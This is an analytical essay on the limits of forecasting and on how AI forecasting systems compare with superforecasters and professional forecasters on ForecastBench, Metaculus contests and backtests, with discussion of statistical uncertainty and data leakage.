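For yes-or-no questions, two runs of the same world are enough to estimate the irreducible error if there are many questions. An event with probability q happens in exactly one of the two runs with probability 2q(1 − q), which is twice the irreducible error. If the runs give different answers to 30 questions out of 100, the best attainable Brier score on such questions is about 0.15. For a forecaster who doesn't know everything about the starting point, the best attainable score is higher, and therefore worse.

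History happens only once, but some researchers have run a small social system several times. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes an experiment known as Music Lab. On a website the researchers built, 14,341 people, recruited mostly from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked.

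Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned the others to one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. All the songs started with no downloads in every world.

Each song's success varied between worlds. The best songs, judged by their popularity among people who could not see the counts, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Market shares differed more between these worlds than between groups of people who chose independently, so the differences did not come only from having different participants. In a second experiment, the website listed songs in order of popularity, which made the counts more influential. Popular songs then became even more popular, and it became harder to predict which songs would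 succeed. A later experiment with 2,930 people from rather different backgrounds had similar results.

According to Salganik and colleagues, record companies may fail to predict hits even if they judge songs and audiences well, because a few early downloads can change what later listeners choose. This is the best evidence in this section for a real limit, since it does not depend on any forecasting method. The limit applies to a forecaster who knows only the songs and the kind of people who will listen. Someone who also knew each listener's taste and the order they would arrive in, or who had seen the first hundred downloads, could probably predict more.

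The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people and AI systems forecast, is using the strategy game Freeciv to rerun events that more closely resemble politics. In this free version of *Civilization*, players build rival civilisations. Researchers can replay a saved game many times from the same point and count how often a war breaks out. They can also change a single decision and see what difference it makes, which would let them test whether an AI can predict the effects of a policy.

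Suppose that war breaks out in 30 of 100 replays of a Freeciv game and an AI had forecast a 50% chance. The true probability is about 30%, so the AI's own error is about (0.5 − 0.3)² = 0.04, and the irreducible error is about 0.21. In a real tournament, researchers would see only one outcome, war or no war, so they couldn't separate the two errors. Researchers can use the game to measure how close a forecaster gets to a known limit, but they can't use it to estimate the limit in world politics, because Freeciv's programmers decided how much chance the game contains.

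### Forecasts with and without search

New information can also make a large difference. Bridgewater, the investment firm that built *AIA Forecaster*, tested the system with and without a search engine. The table gives the resulting Brier scores. The system could not see market prices for the questions in the second and third rows.

| Questions | Without search | With search | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
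| ForecastBench, July 2024 set (498 questions) | 0.123 | 0.114 | not available |
| The 76 of these that came from prediction markets | 0.116 | 0.085 | 0.096 |
| Live markets in August 2025 that closed within days (64 questions) | 0.361 | 0.100 | 0.111 |

In the live test, the system without search did much worse than a forecaster who answered 50% every time. One likely reason is that its training data was out of date, since confident forecasts based on old information can score worse than 50% guesses. The training data for OpenAI's o3, one of the models that Bridgewater tested, ends in May 2024, so it would have been less than two months out of date for the ForecastBench questions but more than a year out of date for the live ones.

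The results for past questions could look too good if the search engine returned articles written after the forecast date. Bridgewater estimates that about 1.65% of the search results had this problem, but leaving out everything suspicious changed the score by only 0.2%. The live test avoids the problem because nobody knew the answers yet, but its 64 questions are too few to show whether the system was better than the market.

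Earlier studies found that search did not help language models forecast. Bridgewater's results suggest that this was because the searches were poor. When its system wrote a fixed set of queries for the weaker of two search engines, its ForecastBench score improved only from 0.123 to 0.122. When the system used the better engine and could choose new queries after reading the first results, the score improved to 0.114.

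This comparison shows how much a forecaster loses without the news, but not that people and markets already following it could gain much more, since the system mostly found information they could have read too.

### Inferring a limit from a plateau

When many methods get similar scores, that suggests missing information, but the methods may instead share a weakness. In Bridgewater's own tests, combining ten runs of the system gave a score of 0.1140 with the mean, 0.1138 with the median and 0.1142 with the mean after dropping the highest and lowest forecasts. The system's correction for hedging improved the score to 0.1076 without any new evidence. All the averages had been too cautious in the same way, so comparing them could not reveal the fault.

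The 160 teams in the Fragile Families Challenge were a more varied group, which makes a shared weakness less likely. But they all learned from the same 2,121 children. Training the best methods on 500, 1,000 and then 2,000 children could test whether the sample size limited their accuracy. If the error were still falling at 2,000, more children would probably improve the forecasts, even without new survey questions. If it had stopped falling, the remaining error could still come from missing information or from a pattern that none of the methods could represent.

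Another check is whether evidence that forecasters already had could be used to predict their errors. Economists' growth forecasts failed this test because one cut to a forecast was likely to be followed by another. When nobody can find such a pattern, the case for a limit is stronger, though a better analyst might still find one later.

Superforecasters, prediction markets and AI systems mostly rely on the same news to predict political events, so similar Brier scores from all of them would not show that they had reached the limit of predictability. If a forecaster reliably beat them by using a source they had ignored, such as shipping records or local court documents, that would prove better scores were possible, though a failed attempt would rule out only the source that was tried.

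## How AI forecasters compare with the best people

In 2022, language models were far less accurate than expert forecasters, according to *Forecasting world events with neural nets*. By the summer of 2026, the best AI systems were about as accurate as the best people on questions that resolve within a few months. Most of the evidence comes from ForecastBench, which compares today's AI systems with superforecasters who answered in 2024, and Metaculus, where professionals and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time.

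### How ForecastBench works

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from regularly updated statistics such as share prices, interest rates and counts of violent events. One might be whether a company's share price will be higher in a month than it is today. The other half are "market questions", which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. For these, forecasters can see the original site's probability from ten days before their own forecasts are due. The overall score gives each half equal weight.

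Thirty-nine superforecasters answered one round of questions in July 2024, while AI systems keep answering new ones. Comparing their raw scores would be unfair if the newer questions were harder or easier. For market questions, ForecastBench corrects for this by subtracting the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. A negative result means the forecaster beat the market.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's public data, reports that the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 on the 57 market questions from 2024 that have resolved, while the market had 0.100. The superforecasters' adjusted score is the difference, −0.017. The best AI system, built by the company Cassi AI, has an adjusted score of −0.022 on later questions.

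Cassi therefore beat the market by slightly more than the superforecasters did. But this is a fair comparison of skill only if the market was equally hard to beat in both periods. If AI traders have made prices more accurate since 2024, the comparison understates Cassi's skill.

### The claim of parity

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters. The p-value for Cassi was 0.41, meaning that if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results are consistent with equal accuracy, but also with a small difference that there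 were too few questions to detect.

AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. These questions suit a machine because answering them mostly involves looking up figures and calculating base rates. In July, Cassi also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, the first AI to do so. The Forecasting Research Institute considered this significant because market questions more often require judgement about one-off events.

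The institute also warned that the margins of error overlap substantially, so the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and its statistical adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but news searches in early October found no results from it.

Early rankings can also change. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters in March 2026 on a preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions. By mid-April, three of the four had fallen below the superforecasters as more questions resolved.

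### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment has a commercial interest in superforecasters staying ahead of AI, but several of the objections in its *Not So Fast* are sound. The superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although randomised trials in the Good Judgment Project had found that teams forecast better than individuals. The company estimates that about eight people answered each question, whereas even its most basic paid work uses at least 16, who can also revise their forecasts. ForecastBench therefore shows that AI has roughly caught up with superforecasters working separately, but not how it compares with a team of them.

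Good Judgment also objects to the questions. Some market questions are about sports or the weather, such as whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record, but a client is more likely to ask about an unfamiliar political crisis with little data. AI developers now know what kind of dataset questions to expect and can prepare for them, which the superforecasters could not do in 2024. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that the superforecasters were also concerned that developers can enter many systems. The best of several hundred entries will usually owe part of its rank to luck.

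Another objection is that some AI systems may simply copy the market. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was given, and it repeated the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Copying a good forecast is sensible, and the superforecasters saw the prices too. One wrote that the current price of 36% seemed "about right". But a system that only copies would not help with questions that have no market.

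Good Judgment also describes a *Financial Times* test that compared forecasts of the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions from an AI system, the market and superforecasters. The AI did about as well as the market, and its explanations show that it relied heavily on market prices. The superforecasters did better. Before the September 2025 rate cut, they put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was at times below 90%.

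That example is weak evidence of skill. If the market gives a rate cut a 92% chance, a forecaster who gives it 100% beats the market's Brier score by only 0.006 if the cut happens but does worse by 0.154 if it does not. Such confidence improves the average score only if the forecaster is right more than 96% of the time. The Federal Reserve normally makes eight rate decisions a year, so it would take many years to tell whether a forecaster is right that often.

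### Has anyone beaten the market?

Dominus compared each of 527 ForecastBench entries with the market on market questions, using results up to August 11, 2026, and found that 442 did significantly worse. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, some entries would appear to beat the market by luck even if none had any skill.

Without that correction, two entries, Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017), beat the market. Dominus argues that the uncorrected figures are fair for these two because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This argument is good for the superforecasters, who were the human baseline from the start, but weaker for Cassi, which the Forecasting Research Institute singled out because it ranked first on the same leaderboard.

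Dominus describes the 442 as worse than the price they were shown, but ForecastBench compares forecasts with the price on the day they are due, ten days after the one forecasters see. The later price is more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084. Someone who copied the displayed price would therefore score about 0.008 worse than the later price on average and, with enough questions, could be among the 442.

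Dominus also calculates that copying the displayed price would score 70.9 on the Brier Index, where higher is better. About three-quarters of the 273 entries on the main leaderboard score no higher than that. The superforecasters score 75.6 and Cassi 76.6.

ForecastBench also runs its own standard models with and without the market price. They score 51.5 without the price, barely better than answering 50% every time, and 68.1 with it, which is lower than they would score by copying the price unchanged. These models lack the search tools that systems such as Cassi can use, so their scores do not show how well a good AI forecaster would do without a market price.

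### Professionals against bots

Metaculus contests avoid the problem of an old human baseline. In spring 2026, ten professional forecasters ("Pros") and 173 AI systems ("bots") answered 99 shared questions, and Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots. It then combined the ten Pros' forecasts into one team forecast and those of the ten best bots into another, usually by taking the median. It chose those bots by their results on other questions, so a bot could not make the team through luck on the shared ones.

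For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome divided by the probability the Pros gave it. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better. If the Pros gave the outcome 60% and the bots gave it 50%, the bots score −18.

| Contest | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
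| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The first five results come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* and the last from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The summer interval is estimated from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson gives for the difference between the teams.

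The bots made no clear progress against the Pros for a year and then nearly matched them. Metaculus has no results comparing the two groups from between spring 2025 and the start of 2026, so it is unclear when the bots improved. Good Judgment wrote in July 2026 that the Pros had won every contest by a large margin, but it did not yet have the spring 2026 result.

In the spring contest, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. According to Metaculus, the bots did worse than the Pros on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and better on numerical ones, though there were too few of each kind to be sure.

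The best individual people still did better than the bots. Nine of the ten Pros beat every individual bot in spring, and four did in summer. Averaging the bots' forecasts helps only if the bots are good enough. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1.

### The Metaculus Cup

AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the four-month Metaculus Cup that ended on September 5, 2026, the first time an AI had won. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the winning system's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it. He beat four startups that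 had raised more than $15 million between them.

A Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot. In the spring contest between Pros and bots, the standard deviation of the score across questions was about 18 points. With that much variation, a forecaster with a true advantage of 2 points per question over a rival would still lose about 22% of fifty-question contests. The Cup scores forecasts differently, so this figure is only a rough guide.

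If the ten best people and the ten best AI systems in the Cup were equally good, and no other entrant could reach the top five, AI systems would still take at least three of the top five places half the time. They would take first, second and at least one of the next three places about 20% of the time. The September result is therefore quite likely even if AI has no advantage. Liang's system was also leading a separate contest for AI systems at the time, which makes it less likely that he won by luck alone.

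The strongest human forecasters do not always enter the Cup, which has a prize pool of only $5,000. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author has worked with the AI company Preseen, compares Cup results to exhibition matches. Not every AI system does well. In spring 2026, Preseen's system came third, but *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that Metaculus's own entry, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a news service, came only 33rd of the 54 forecasters who answered most of the questions.

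### Is progress levelling off?

If the best people are already near the limit, AI should catch up with them and then stop improving. The Metaculus results are consistent with AI having reached a limit, but also with AI still improving and happening to be level with people in 2026. The change from −1.25 to −0.26 between spring and summer was far too small to be statistically significant (p = 0.784).

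Even a real lead could be hard to detect. If the bots were truly 5 points ahead, a contest as precise as the spring contest would show a significant difference about four times in five, but one as imprecise as the summer contest only about one time in three. Measuring a team's advantage to within one point would take roughly 1,300 questions.

ForecastBench provides some evidence that AI forecasters kept improving through the middle of 2026, although its published index barely shows it. The highest AI index on market questions rose only from 75.8 in April to 76.6 in August. But ForecastBench calculates the index using the average difficulty of all its market questions, which rose over those months. This lowered the superforecasters' index from 80.3 to 75.6, even though their forecasts dated from 2024 and had not changed. After correcting for this, the best AI went from about 0.002 Brier points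 worse than the market to 0.022 better. The best AIs in April and August were different systems answering partly different questions, so some of the gain could be luck.

Results for models with no special tools are less encouraging. Metaculus gave many models the same instructions and news summaries and scored them against each other. In spring 2026, GPT-5.2 scored 8.6 on its high reasoning setting, and o3, which OpenAI released about eight months before GPT-5.2, scored 8.5. GPT-5.1 scored 11.3, but the margins of error for all three overlap. For the first time, none of Metaculus's own bots reached the top ten. The winner, GreeneiBot2, ran several kinds of news and web search in parallel and took screenshots of the pages that would settle each question. Better research may therefore explain much of the recent improvement, though Metaculus did not test which parts of GreeneiBot2 improved its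 score.

The human standard can also change, because many top forecasters now use AI for research and their forecasts may improve as AI does. If AI and human forecasters stayed equally accurate for years, this could mean that both had reached a limit, or that people kept adopting whatever AI did well.

In spring 2026, forecasts by Pros and bots typically differed by about as much as 60% differs from 50%. Two perfect reasoners with the same information would always give the same probability, so at least one team had missed or misjudged some information and could still improve.

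This proves only that a small improvement is possible. If two forecasts are ten percentage points apart, the Brier score of their average is 0.0025 lower than the mean of their two scores. The room for improvement could be much larger, because comparing the teams cannot reveal mistakes they both make.

AI forecasters also have faults that developers should be able to fix. Telling the Future mentions an inability to read some web pages, overconfidence in their own reasoning and mistakes in applying probability. It takes the more easily fixed faults as a sign that AI forecasters are not close to the best accuracy they could reach, though nobody has measured how much these faults reduce accuracy.

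Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people has held so far, because no comparison with top professionals shows a clear AI lead. But the contests cover only short periods. Metaculus's spring questions resolved between January and May 2026, and the Cup lasts four months. ForecastBench includes questions about events up to ten years ahead, but most of its resolved questions are among the shortest. These results can't show whether a better forecaster's advantage shrinks over longer periods, as Barak and Edelman expect.

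### Conditional and causal questions

A government choosing between policies faces a conditional question: what would happen if it adopted each one? About a year before Astral Codex Ten published *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The systems seemed not to fully understand what these questions mean. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters. The institute is preparing a new test.

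Researchers can score a conditional forecast only if its condition comes true, so if each condition has a 10% chance, they need about a thousand questions to score a hundred. They can find some errors sooner by checking whether a model's forecasts are consistent. Suppose a model gives a recession a 30% chance overall, 40% if the Democrats win the next election and 35% if they lose. The overall chance must lie between the other two, so at least one of these numbers is wrong. But a model can pass this test and still be badly wrong about recessions.

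As the embassy evacuation example showed, even an accurate conditional forecast may not reveal what a decision would cause. One remedy is to split the forecast into many cases. To judge how an election would affect the economy, a forecaster could compare Democratic and Republican victories under each combination of conditions, such as a strong or weak economy beforehand and war or peace. Ten such yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a person but feasible for an AI. At least one company already does something like this, but Astral Codex Ten reports no known studies of how well it works. The method fails if the forecaster omits an important factor that affects both the election and the economy, and only one of the 1,024 situations will occur. The Forecasting Research Institute is using replays of Freeciv for these reasons.

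### Forecasts of AI progress

Astral Codex Ten reports that top human and AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous unsolved problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. The usual method of starting from a base rate and adjusting it slightly may work badly in a field changing this fast.

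Some experts think this could still be bad luck, because the outcomes all share a cause. Suppose forecasters give each of ten milestones a 10% chance this year, and all ten happen. If the milestones were independent, the forecasts implied a one in ten billion chance of this, and were almost certainly wrong. If all ten depended on whether a single training method worked, the chance was 10%. Repeated misses over several years are harder to attribute to bad luck, unless the same cause explains them all.

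Asking an AI forecaster to assume that progress will be fast does not seem to fix this. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that current systems respond by raising every estimate related to AI without working out what faster progress would imply. Someone using an AI forecaster to choose between AI policies therefore has particular reason to distrust its answers.

### Testing horizons of years

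Hindustan Times quotes a forecaster at the AI company Mantic who thinks that people are still better at forecasts over several years, though he admits that good AI forecasters have not existed long enough for a rigorous test. Researchers can avoid the wait by running a backtest, in which a model forecasts past events as if they had not happened yet. *Forecasting world events with neural nets* did this in 2022, using models that made a new forecast for each day a question had been open, based only on the news available by then.

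As with economic forecasts, a backtest is worthless if the model's training data or search results already contain the answer. Paleka and colleagues warn that the choice of questions can also reveal the answers.

Suppose that in 2024 a website asked whether each of a hundred events would happen before 2030. By October 2026, 12 of them have happened. A researcher who builds a backtest from the resolved questions will have only those 12, because the other 88 events could still happen. A model that answers 100% every time will get a perfect score. A sensible forecaster who gave each event a 30% chance will get a Brier score of 0.49, worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

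A question can also hint at its answer if its author already knew what happened. Few people in January 2023 would have asked whether Silicon Valley Bank would fail by the end of March, so a model given this question in a backtest can guess that something went wrong at the bank. Researchers can avoid this problem by using every question that a forecasting website published at the time, or by asking the same question about every large bank.

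Astral Codex Ten suggests testing long-range forecasting by removing all knowledge of modern events from an AI and asking it to forecast them. It is hard to verify that an existing model has lost that knowledge, so it would be safer to train a new one only on old text. A model trained on text from before 2014, for example, could forecast elections, wars and economic growth one, two, five and ten years ahead. Researchers could score the forecasts immediately and see how fast accuracy declines as the horizon lengthens.

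The training text would need reliable dates, because a web page from 2010 may contain a paragraph added in 2020. Later stages of training could also leak information if they used examples written by people or models with information about recent events. Researchers could check for leaks by asking the model about things nobody could have predicted, such as winning lottery numbers. If it did better than chance, its training would have included later text.

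A model trained only on older text would have less to learn from than a current one, so it would probably be a weaker forecaster. If its ten-year forecasts were poor, that would not prove that a stronger model would do equally badly. Tetlock's 25-year study offers a useful direct comparison with people. A model trained only on text from before 1997 could answer the same questions about nuclear weapons and borders that his specialists answered that year. But its score on nuclear weapons would depend heavily on its forecasts for India, Pakistan and North Korea, as the specialists' scores did.
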